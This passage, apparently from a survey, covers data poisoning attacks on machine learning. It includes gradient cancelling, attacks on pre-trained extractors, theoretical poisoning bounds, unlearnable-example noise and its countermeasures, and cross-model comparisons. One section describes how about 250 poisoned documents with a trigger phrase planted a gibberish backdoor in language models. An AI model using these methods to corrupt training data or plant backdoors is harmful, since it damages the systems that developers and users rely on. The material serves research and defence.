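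The main tests of gradient cancelling used tens of thousands of training images, so its results don't depend on very small training sets. But those sets are still small by current standards, and the attack has to calculate gradients for the whole clean set. Its results on TinyImageNet probably predict its performance on larger datasets better than its results on MNIST do, though they come from a single dataset of 100,000 images.

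### Attacks on pre-trained feature extractors

Many developers no longer train a whole network. They freeze one that someone else has trained on a large collection of images and use it as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. They then train only a final linear layer, the "head", on their own labelled data. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attacker can poison the head when the extractor is trustworthy.

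They tested two cases, both with CIFAR-10 as the labelled data and 1,500 poisoned images for 50,000 clean ones. In "fine-tuning", the extractor had also learned from CIFAR-10, but without the labels. In "transfer learning", it had learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Only the head learns here, although fine-tuning often means adjusting the whole network. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

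| Attack at a 3% poisoning rate | Fine-tuning (89.71% clean) | Transfer learning (93.03% clean) |
|---|---|---|
| TGDA, limited changes | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| Gradient cancelling, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient cancelling, limited changes | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Feature matching, strict setting | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, looser setting | 12.44 | 33.45 |

Without limits on the poisoned images, gradient cancelling does far more damage here than to a network trained from scratch. A linear head has a convex training loss, so if the gradients cancel at the target parameters, training will settle there rather than at some other point. But the poisoned images are noise, with values about 100 times the normal size in fine-tuning and 290 times in transfer learning. Clipping the values and penalising changes to the original photographs removed most of the damage.

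Harmful features are easier to find than images that produce them. Poisoned features that the researchers put straight into the head's training data almost exactly reproduced the target in fine-tuning, with a loss of 36.61 points against the target's 36.71. Those features were only slightly outside the normal range. But an attacker usually can't insert features directly and has to find an image that the extractor will turn into them. Biggio and colleagues described the same obstacle for email.

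In feature matching, the attacker first chooses target parameters for the head, then uses gradient cancelling to find harmful features, and finally alters real photographs until the extractor gives them similar features. For each set of harmful features, the attacker starts from the training photograph whose features are already closest. A penalty keeps the altered photograph close to the original. A weaker penalty makes the attack stronger but the noise easier to see.

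In fine-tuning, the strict setting kept the poisoned images within the normal range, so the accuracy loss of 6.30 points is a fair measure of a reasonably well-hidden attack. The loss of 21.53 points in transfer learning is less convincing because 12% of the poisoned images had abnormally large values, and removing them cut the loss to 7.21 points. With the looser setting, removing the abnormal images cut the loss from 33.45 points to 6.65, so the stronger attack did less harm than the strict one once those images were removed.

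The results were similar with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, as the extractor, so its higher accuracy gave the head little extra protection. Gradient cancelling lowered accuracy from 98.90% by 40.12 points without limits and by 4.28 points with them. Feature matching lowered it by 6.33 points after abnormal images were removed.

### Attacks early in training

*Let the Neurons Die* (September 2026) describes an attack on the early stages of training. The attack exploits a property of ReLU, a function in many neural networks that replaces negative values with zero. If a neuron outputs zero for every input, its gradient is also zero, so ordinary training can't reactivate it.

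One version of the attack changes only the order of the network's training samples. Choosing which 75 samples came first lowered MNIST accuracy after one pass through the data from 92.96% to 91.95%. The network kept improving but was still less accurate than an unpoisoned one after five passes. This version requires control of the training process, which few people other than an insider or an outsourced trainer would have.

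Another version adds specially made samples and doesn't require the attacker to control their order. It still reduced accuracy substantially after five passes. These results aren't directly comparable with the 9.55 points from gradient cancelling, because Lu and colleagues trained their networks until the loss stopped improving. A network that is behind after five passes may catch up later, unless too many of its neurons have stopped responding.

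## How much poison an attack needs

Experiments show what one attack achieves at one poisoning rate, but they can't show whether a better attack would need less poison or a better learning algorithm would lose less accuracy. Mathematical limits partly answer both questions.

### The malicious-noise bound

The oldest limit comes from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which they first presented in 1988. In their model, each training sample is clean with probability 1 − b. With probability b, an attacker supplies it and chooses both its features and its label. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li proved that a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if b is less than ε/(1 + ε). Put the other way round, no learner can guarantee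 an error rate below

b/(1 − b),

however much data or computing power it has. If b is 3%, this is 0.03/0.97, or 3.1%. Since b is a share of the whole training set, b/(1 − b) is the poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 3%, then, no learner can promise fewer than 3% errors.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner can't tell apart. Suppose a training set has 9,700 clean samples and 300 poisoned ones, and that 300 of the clean samples are copies of a single input. Two candidate rules agree on everything except this input, which one labels A and the other labels B. Whichever label is correct, the attacker adds 300 copies of the input with the other label. The training set contains 300 copies with each label either way, so the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, the classifier misclassifies this input every time it appears, which is 3.1% of the time. Collecting more data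 doesn't help, because the two labels stay equally common. Kearns and Li's own version uses four inputs and separate streams of positive and negative samples.

The bound must be halved if the classifier can answer at random. A classifier that picks A or B at random is wrong half the time in both situations, so its error rate is only about 1.5%. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) found an algorithm that gets as close as desired to this halved limit, ½ · b/(1 − b), for any set of rules that is learnable from a reasonable amount of data. Earlier work had shown that no learner can do better. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) also gives the halved limit.

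An attacker who can choose which clean samples to replace is stronger, at least in theory. Researchers call this "nasty noise", and Blanc notes that it raises the limit for classifiers without randomness to 2b, or 6% when b is 3%. In practice, Lu and colleagues found little difference between replacing random clean images with poisoned ones and adding poisoned images to the clean set. Gradient cancelling lowered the accuracy of their convolutional network on MNIST by 9.62 points with replacement and 9.55 with addition. They point out that an attacker would do better to remove the most important images.

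### Why real data may differ from the worst case

The proof depends on an input that recurs often, which Blanc calls a "heavy" point. Blanc argues that in practice a developer could memorise the right label for it. Without heavy points, even a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can reach the halved limit. Two photographs of stop signs are almost never identical, so the original bound is probably too pessimistic for a street-sign classifier.

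Attackers also do better than random mistakes. If every label has the same probability η of being wrong, a rule with a true error rate of e disagrees with the labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)e.

When 40% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and a rule that is wrong on one input in ten disagrees with 42%. The better rule disagrees with fewer labels at any error rate below 50%. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this ordering lets a learner succeed despite random label errors, given enough samples. It also helps explain why random flips had to affect more than a third of the labels before they reduced a linear SVM to guessing.

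In another respect, the bound is too optimistic, because it describes the best possible learner. In the example, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the mixed training set makes at most 300 mistakes, because the correct rule is wrong only on the 300 poisoned samples. The chosen rule can therefore be wrong on at most 300 of the 9,700 clean samples, or 3.1%. But at a similar poisoning rate, gradient cancelling lowered the accuracy of every model Lu and colleagues tested by at least 6 points.

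Those models minimise a loss that depends on how wrong each answer is, not just on the number of mistakes, so a few extreme samples can outweigh many ordinary ones. Minimising the number of mistakes directly is often too slow. Kearns and Li showed that, for one simple family of rules, a fast algorithm would need a better approximation method for set cover, a classic hard problem, to approach the best possible tolerance.

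### The reachability threshold

Gradient cancelling looks for poison that would make training stay at chosen target parameters. Lu and colleagues also worked out when such poison can exist. If w is the list of target weights and ε is the poisoning rate, the average gradients at w have to satisfy

g_clean + ε g_poison = 0.

Taking the inner product with w, which means multiplying each entry by the matching weight and adding up the results, gives an equation between ordinary numbers:

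⟨w, g_clean⟩ + ε⟨w, g_poison⟩ = 0.

If the first term is positive, training on the clean data would shrink the target weights, so the poison has to push them outwards with equal strength.

In logistic regression, the strength of that push has a limit. Let t = y(w·x) for a sample with features x and a label y of +1 or −1, so that t is positive when the target model agrees with the label. The sample's loss is log(1 + e^−t), and it contributes

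−t/(1 + e^t)

to the inner product. The attacker wants this to be as negative as possible. It is −0.19 when t is 0.5, −0.28 when t is 1.28, and only −0.03 when t is 5, because logistic regression learns almost nothing from a sample that it already classifies with confidence. No sample can go below about −0.28, however extreme its features. The attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ ⟨w, g_clean⟩ / 0.28.

If the inner product is 0.1, the attacker needs about 36 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones to reach the target. With 3 per 100, the attacker can reach only targets whose inner product is below about 0.008.

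If the features can take any value, this rate is also enough for two-class logistic regression, and the attacker can put all the poison at one point in line with the clean gradient. Lu and colleagues tested this on 200 artificial samples with two features, using target models that got every answer wrong. Poisoning lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% once the rate reached the threshold. Limits on the feature values can only raise the required rate.

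If the inner product is negative, there is no threshold. The poison then has to pull the weights inwards, and a sample that the target model gets badly wrong can pull with unlimited strength.

Least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, has no threshold either. Its loss is ½(w·x − y)², so a sample contributes t(t − y) to the inner product, where t is now the prediction w·x. The attacker can choose any y, so a single sample with t = 1 and y = 1,001 contributes −1,000, enough to offset 10,000 clean samples whose average is 0.1. Lu and colleagues reached their target at every poisoning rate they tried, but when they used less poison, it had to lie further from the clean data. If y had to be +1 or −1, t(t − y) could not fall below −0.25, and there would be a threshold.

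The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier that works on features from the earlier layers. Its gradients also have to cancel, so a similar condition is necessary. The condition isn't sufficient, because the same poison must also cancel the gradients of every earlier layer, and training from a random start may still end at different parameters.

### What the threshold does not limit

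The threshold applies to one exact set of weights, and a different set may do the same damage with fewer poisoned samples. In a three-sample example from Lu and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression labels everything positive. Doubling its weights doesn't change the labels, but an attacker would need about two-thirds as many poisoned samples as clean ones to make training produce the doubled weights. On MNIST, halving the convolutional network's target weights lowered the threshold from 98 to 42 poisoned images per 100 clean ones without changing the network's predictions.

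A high threshold doesn't mean the target is harmful, either. One set of logistic regression weights for MNIST lowers accuracy by 70.87 points and has a threshold of 115 per 100, while another has a threshold of 233 per 100 but lowers accuracy by 8.97 points.

An attacker who falls short of the threshold can still do a lot of harm. The table shows how far gradient cancelling lowered accuracy, in percentage points, as the number of poisoned images per 100 clean ones increased.

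| Model and dataset | Target's loss | Threshold per 100 | 3 per 100 | 10 per 100 | 100 per 100 | At threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 115 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 248 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 129 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
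| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 108 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

At the threshold, the attack nearly reproduces its target model, but most of the damage takes far less poison. The first 3 poisoned images per 100 lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points, and the next 97 lowered it by only 4.60 more. An attacker who can add only a few poisoned images may therefore do best to aim for a model that would take more poison to reproduce.

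These thresholds come from the formula for two classes, which Lu and colleagues found more informative in their tests. The limit they proved for several classes is about four times lower for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and eleven times lower for TinyImageNet. With clipped images, the convolutional network lost 12.50 points of accuracy at 10 poisoned images per 100 clean ones and only 13.32 points at 100 per 100.

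### Why some datasets are harder to poison

The same attack can greatly reduce accuracy on one dataset and barely change it on another. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers at a poisoning rate of 3%. On each dataset, the four attacks mostly did about equally well, which suggests that the data mattered more than the method. The table gives the results of the best attack on a linear SVM. Adult contains census records, Dogfish contains pictures of dogs and fish, and Enron contains spam and legitimate email.

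| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

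The values in the last two columns are measured along the direction of the clean classifier's weights. Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes, spread is the standard deviation within a class, and the permitted range is the distance between the most extreme values a poisoned sample may have. Datasets with well-separated, compact classes and a narrow permitted range were the hardest to poison.

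A one-feature example shows why. Suppose the classes sit at −2 and 2, and the weight can only be 1 or −1, a simplification that Suya and colleagues also use. The attacker wants to flip the weight, so that the classifier gives the opposite answer to nearly everything. The best attack places wrongly labelled samples at both ends of the permitted range. Flipping the weight raises the average hinge loss on the clean data from 0 to 3. If the permitted range runs from −10 to 10, flipping lowers the loss on each poisoned sample by 11, so the attacker needs about 27 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones (3/11). If the range runs from −100 to 100, 3 per 100 are enough. With the narrower range, moving the classes closer together, to −0.5 and 0.5, lowers the requirement to about 9 per 100.

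If the attacker can't flip the weight's sign, the poison can still shift the decision boundary. This causes few errors when the classes are compact and far apart, because few samples lie near the boundary.

Suya and colleagues also proved an upper limit for linear classifiers in general. Training could always have kept the clean classifier, so the total loss after poisoning can't exceed the clean classifier's loss on the same mixture. The error rate is therefore at most

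clean loss + ε × (largest loss on a permitted sample).

With a clean hinge loss of 0.05 and a permitted range of 2, the largest loss is 3, so at a poisoning rate of 3% the error rate can't exceed 14%. With a permitted range of 10, the limit is 38%. The true worst case may be much lower.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how well a dataset resists poison. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary, which cut the clean error from 2.9% to 0.2%, but the attack did slightly more damage than before. Adult had many errors before poisoning and few extra ones afterward. The two ratios fit the pattern for Adult only if they exclude the samples that the clean classifier already gets wrong.

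The filtered Enron results also show how much worse a practical algorithm can do than the best possible learner. Some linear rule gets 99.8% of the clean emails right, so the linear rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the clean and poisoned emails together should get only about 3% of the clean ones wrong. The SVM got a third of the test emails wrong.

The evidence for the two ratios is mostly a correlation across seven datasets, two of which are versions of Enron. Suya and colleagues say the ratios can't predict the actual increase in error. In one test, outlier filters raised Enron's ratio of separation to permitted range from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still added 25.6 points of error, down from 31.9. The ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18, which may be why the improvement was so small.

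Better features may help more. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks at different stages of training. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and the damage fell, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. Lu, Yang and colleagues found that a more accurate feature extractor gave little extra protection, but they used all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and a different attack. Suya and colleagues also kept every poisoned feature within the range of the clean ones.

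### Why 250 documents can plant a backdoor

All these limits depend on the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, but an experiment on language models appeared to show that the ratio hardly matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words).

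Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned samples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when Souly and colleagues varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

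The gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues call "denial-of-service" is a backdoor, despite the name, and not availability poisoning. They counted it as a success only if the text became much less coherent with the trigger than without it. Their attacker also wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, and in the fine-tuning tests, poisoned models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models without poison. The study therefore offers no evidence that 250 documents can lower general accuracy, and some evidence that these particular documents did not.

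The likely reason is that clean documents give the model almost no information about what should follow a backdoor's trigger phrase if that phrase never appears in ordinary text, so adding more of them changes little. An attack on general accuracy has to change answers that the clean data directly supports, so it needs more poison as the clean data grows. In the logistic regression example with an inner product of 0.1, the attacker needs about 360 poisoned samples for 1,000 clean ones and about 360,000 for a million.

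Measurements of attacks on general accuracy also fit this explanation. The two older attacks became weaker on larger training sets even though the number of poisoned images grew in proportion to the number of clean ones. Souly and colleagues say their tests cover a narrow subset of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more poison.

A fixed number of poisoned samples can still ruin a classifier's general accuracy if nothing limits how extreme they are. For example, a single distant point can disable an SVM.

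## Altering every training sample slightly

The limits on added poison depend on clean samples staying in the training set and counteracting it. An attacker who can alter every sample can remove that protection without adding samples or changing labels. In most of the experiments below, each colour value in an image changes by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. A network trained on the altered images often does little better than guessing on clean ones.

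An insider with write access could alter every training sample slightly. Lu and colleagues consider this less realistic than adding samples, because the attacker must already have compromised the developer's database. Most of the research is instead meant for people who publish images and don't want others to train on them. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted a selfie that still works as a profile picture but is useless for training a face recognition system. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) add that a social media company could alter its users' pictures this way to keep its data advantage over rivals.

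### Noise that lowers the training loss

Error-minimising noise makes each image as easy as possible to classify. Huang, Ma and colleagues produce it by alternating between training a network and adjusting the noise:

1. Train a network for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Change each image slightly, several times over, in the direction that lowers the network's loss on the correct label.
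3. Trim the noise wherever it exceeds 8 levels.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the network makes almost no mistakes on the altered images.
5. Discard the network and publish the images.

In symbols, the method solves

min over θ of the average of [min over δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)], with no entry of δ larger than 8/255.

Here both levels minimise the same loss, unlike in the two-level problems of earlier sections, where the attacker maximises one loss while training minimises another. The noise can differ for every image, or all the images in a class can share one pattern. A shared pattern is quicker to make but easier to discover.

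### Noise that raises the loss

Fowl and colleagues instead train a network on clean data, freeze it, and change each image over 250 small steps to raise the network's loss. Each image keeps its original label. This is a standard way to make adversarial examples, the disguised inputs that attackers use for evasion, but here the images go into the training set.

A second version shifts every image in a class towards the same wrong class, so that the frozen network classifies all the dogs as cats, for example. On ImageNet, this version cut accuracy to 1.45%, compared with 36.63% for the first. The table gives accuracy on clean test images for a ResNet-18 trained on each set.

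| Noise | Dataset | Trained on clean images | Trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, per image | CIFAR-10 | 94.77% | 19.93% |
| Error-minimising, per class | CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 16.42% |
| Error-minimising, per class | ImageNet, 100 classes | 76.52% | 2.70% |
| Error-maximising | CIFAR-10 | 94.56% | 6.25% |
| Error-maximising, chosen wrong class | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 66.56% | 1.45% |

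The error-maximising noise left the network less accurate than guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%. Huang, Ma and colleagues had also tried error-maximising noise on individual images and found that it didn't stop the network from learning. They used 20 steps instead of 250, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### What the network learns instead

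The usual explanation is that the noise acts as a shortcut. If every picture of a dog carries a faint pattern that goes with the label "dog", a network can reduce its loss by learning the pattern before it has learned much about dogs. Once the loss is close to zero, the gradients are too, so further training changes the network little. Clean test images don't carry the pattern, so the network lacks the feature it learned to rely on.

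Error-maximising noise supplies a misleading shortcut made of real features from another class. A network trained on dogs altered to resemble cats learns to associate those cat features with the label "dog", and then labels clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this by giving each altered image the label that the frozen network predicted for it. This raised accuracy on clean images from 6.25% to 75.69%. With the original labels, the trained network classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without the noise.

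Yu and colleagues (2022) found that, for every method they examined, a linear classifier could separate the classes almost perfectly using only the noise. A linear shortcut therefore became the leading explanation for why the noise works. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, consider this explanation incomplete. A linear classifier trained on altered CIFAR-10 images still classifies more than 30% of clean images correctly, while a deep network's accuracy can fall to 10%. If the noise were only a linear shortcut, the linear classifier should be at least as easy to fool as the deep network. Error-maximising noise barely affected a two-layer network, whose accuracy went from 56.15% to 55.78%, but it cut ResNet-18's from 94.45% to 11.21%.

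Zhu and colleagues instead propose mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They compared the features that a network extracts from an altered image with those from the clean original. Methods that reduced the mutual information more also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Lower mutual information could be just a side effect of effective noise, but when they designed noise to lower it, by making the features within each class as alike as possible, accuracy fell to 9.95%, the lowest of the methods they compared.

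Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, studied training itself by counting the groups of weights where a small change still had a large effect on the training loss. With error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, the network had about a fifth as many as in clean training, which fits the idea that learning stops early. With error-maximising noise it had 1.6 times as many, so that network keeps learning the wrong things. The count is a poor guide to accuracy, though. On 100 ImageNet classes, five of the six methods gave a higher count than clean training even though accuracy was 5% or less.

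### When some images stay clean

The effect largely disappears if the developer also has some clean images. Huang, Ma and colleagues altered part of CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise and compared training on the whole dataset with training on the clean part alone.

| Share of images altered | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
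| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

The clean images have no added pattern, so the network can fit them only by learning their real content, which also helps it classify the test images. Huang, Styborski and colleagues found the same with eight methods in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2024). Accuracy was between 10% and 33% when they altered every image, but between 85% and 89% when they altered 80% of them.

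Their results fit poorly with their argument that the altered images remain unlearnable in a mixture because the clean part alone gives similar accuracy. The clean fifth of the data alone gave about 77%, and adding the altered images raised accuracy by eight points or more. Fowl and colleagues also saw a gain, from 82.30% to 85.34%, when a tenth of the images were clean.

This makes the method a different threat from adding a few harmful samples. Altering 80% of a training set, or 400 images for every 100 clean ones, lowered the network's accuracy by about 8 points. Deleting the same images would have lowered it by almost 11. Gradient cancelling, with pixel values outside the normal range, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by nearly 14 points with 3 poisoned images per 100. Its poison counteracts the clean data, whereas unlearnable noise only makes the images that carry it easier to fit. An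 insider who can reach only part of the data would therefore do better with another attack.

An insider with access to all the training data risks detection, because a fall in accuracy to 20% is obvious on a clean test set. But if the insider adds the same class patterns to the test images, the network will probably score very well until it is used on unaltered images.

The noise can also work on a single class if it covers every image in that class. When Huang, Ma and colleagues altered all the bird images in CIFAR-10, the network misclassified almost all clean birds and did about as well as before on the other classes. They then altered the photographs of 50 people in a face recognition set of more than 10,000. The system recognised those 50 people 16% of the time and the others 86% of the time. With error-maximising noise, the rate for the 50 people fell to 8%.

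Face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, still worked fairly well on the 50 people, because the network had learned how to compare faces from everyone else's photographs.

### Removing the noise

Small changes to the images during training can disrupt the pattern. The mildest are data augmentations such as Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. JPEG compression works better because it discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including much of the noise. Adversarial training goes further by finding, at each step, the small change that would most mislead the network and training on the changed image, so the network can't rely on any faint pattern.

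Self-supervised training learns features without labels by matching differently cropped and coloured versions of each image, then fits a linear classifier to those features. The table shows how well Huang, Styborski and colleagues' ResNet-18 classified clean CIFAR-10 test images after each kind of training.

| Training images | Ordinary | Mixup | Adversarial | JPEG and greyscale | Self-supervised |
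|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.86% | 95.46% | 89.57% | 82.40% | 90.55% |
| Error-minimising | 32.53% | 54.19% | 89.31% | 82.12% | 88.45% |
| Error-maximising | 12.45% | 33.27% | 85.67% | 81.10% | 75.77% |
| CUDA | 21.89% | 21.75% | 48.58% | 21.94% | 66.58% |
| IRP | 10.39% | 16.03% | 32.21% | 29.42% | 43.24% |

With adversarial training or compression, a network trained on images poisoned by either of the 2021 methods does nearly as well as one trained on clean images with the same treatment. But heavy compression lowers accuracy on clean data by 11 points, and Fowl and colleagues note that adversarial training cuts the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91%.

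CUDA and IRP hold up better because they blur images instead of adding faint noise. CUDA blurs each class with its own random filter. IRP, which Huang, Styborski and colleagues introduced, does the same and then partly reverses the blur with a second filter. Both methods reduce image quality. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original, IRP's ImageNet pictures score 0.775 and CUDA's 0.561.

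Other countermeasures target unlearnable examples specifically. Zhu and colleagues tested six of them against eight kinds of noise, including their own. For every kind of noise, at least one countermeasure brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to 86% or more.

A developer may also be able to detect the noise. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reviewed a method that designs noise without knowing the developer's network, and showed that the altered images can be detected because a linear classifier separates them so easily. The same check would probably miss error-maximising noise, which Zhu and colleagues found about as hard to separate as clean data.

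### Does the protection last?

Lu and colleagues cite criticism from 2022 that this research provides "a false sense of security". *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) makes the same criticism in its title. Timing is the owner's main difficulty. Huang, Ma and colleagues assume that owners can't change their images after publishing them, while a developer who has collected the images can wait for a better countermeasure, or try several and keep whichever scores best on a few clean photographs.

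The owner also can't know what the developer will train. Ye and colleagues used altered images to train networks that did several jobs at once, such as recognising scenes, estimating depth and dividing a picture into regions. The alterations barely lowered performance, about as little as random noise did. Even scene classification was largely unaffected, so the noise may have been too weak for this dataset. The test therefore doesn't prove that no noise could work across tasks.

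Pre-training is a more common obstacle, since many developers start from a network that has already learned from other images. Such a network can already recognise objects, so it relies less on the shortcut that the added noise provides. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, trained a ResNet-18 on altered CIFAR-10 images. Trained from scratch, it reached 16.42% accuracy with error-minimising noise and 10.67% with a later variant. When pre-trained on ImageNet, it reached 61.82% and 82.72%, against 84.10% for clean images.

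Li and colleagues responded with a method called BAIT. To make the noise, they add one class's pattern to images of other classes and adjust the pattern until a pre-trained network assigns those images to the pattern's class. The pattern then overrides what the network has already learned, and accuracy fell to 14.40%. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 20 raised accuracy only to 27.48%, but a setting of 10 raised it to 68.08%. Li and colleagues discount that result because such heavy compression visibly damages the images. A developer who only wants an accurate classifier may not care how the images look, though 68% is still 16 points below what clean images would give.

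Zhu and colleagues concede that the best countermeasures defeat their noise, but argue that these also lower accuracy on clean data. One countermeasure lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 94.45% to 93.29%, and restored accuracy to 91.42% on images with error-minimising noise.

Another way to answer the charge of false security is to prove a limit on the test accuracy a model can reach from the altered data. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes work that derives certified upper bounds on this accuracy. Such a bound would answer the charge only for the models and training methods that its proof covers.

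Researchers are now extending the idea to models that handle both images and text. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) aims to stop people from fine-tuning large vision-language models on data without permission. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) warns that such models may resist existing methods because they are larger and already extensively trained.

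## How the three model families compare under the same attack

Most of the attacks described so far target one kind of model. The dictionary attack corrupts a spam filter's word counts, and gradient cancelling exploits the way a network trains, so their results can't show whether Naive Bayes is easier to poison than a neural network. Answering that requires running the same attack on several models with the same data. The few researchers who have done this mostly flipped labels at random, and they disagree about which model loses the least accuracy.

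### Random flips on security data

Paracha, Arshad and colleagues at Birmingham City University compared six algorithms, including one from each of the three families, in *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning* (2024). They used four two-class security datasets, ranging from 1,367 samples (BotDroid) to 692,703 (CIC-IDS-2017), and flipped 5% to 25% of the training labels at random.

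The only neural network was a perceptron, a single-layer network that draws a straight boundary. The models outside the three families were a decision tree, which sorts samples by a series of tests on their features, a random forest, which averages many such trees, and k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new sample the majority label of the k most similar training samples. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers flipped 10% of the labels.

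| Model | UNSW-NB15 | BotDroid | CIC-IDS-2017 | CTU-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM and Gaussian Naive Bayes | 72.1% → 68.7% | 79.7% → 50.7% | 84.6% → 50.8% | 68.6% → 77.3% |
| Perceptron | 35.0% → 75.2% | 97.3% → 86.2% | 70.8% → 43.9% | 70.1% → 57.7% |
| Decision tree | 99.9% → 83.6% | 97.8% → 88.1% | 100.0% → 85.1% | 99.8% → 83.4% |
| Random forest | 99.9% → 93.8% | 98.2% → 95.6% | 100.0% → 97.5% | 99.8% → 96.0% |
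| K-nearest neighbours | 81.2% → 79.1% | 96.9% → 94.8% | 99.5% → 97.0% | 97.6% → 94.9% |

The SVM and Gaussian Naive Bayes share a row because the paper gives the same figures for both on all four datasets, before and after poisoning. Algorithms this different would hardly ever match on every figure. Someone may have copied one model's results into the other's row or run the same model twice, so the comparison can't show which of the two is harder to poison.

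The perceptron's results on UNSW-NB15 are also suspect. Its clean accuracy was 35%, worse than a coin toss. Accuracy rose to 75% after poisoning, which probably means training had gone wrong before the attack.

Paracha and colleagues conclude that poisoning barely affects SVMs and Gaussian Naive Bayes, although the accuracy they report for both models fell by 29 points on BotDroid and 34 on CIC-IDS-2017. They base this conclusion partly on how little the models' internal values changed. On BotDroid, for example, the class probabilities in Naive Bayes moved only from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.54 and 0.46. But these probabilities look like the shares of training samples that carry each label. Flipping 10% of the labels at random would change the first share to 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.54, regardless of where the decision boundary ended up.

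The random forest's results are more convincing. It kept at least 93.8% accuracy on every dataset at this poisoning rate, while the single decision tree lost 10 to 16 percentage points.

### Random flips on images

Khan and Abusaqer found a similar advantage for random forests in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They trained three models on 8,000 images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and tested each on another 2,000. They flipped labels by giving randomly chosen images a random wrong label. For comparison, they planted a backdoor by adding a small white square to some images and labelling all of those images as one class. The table gives the loss of accuracy on clean test images in percentage points.

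| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 20% backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
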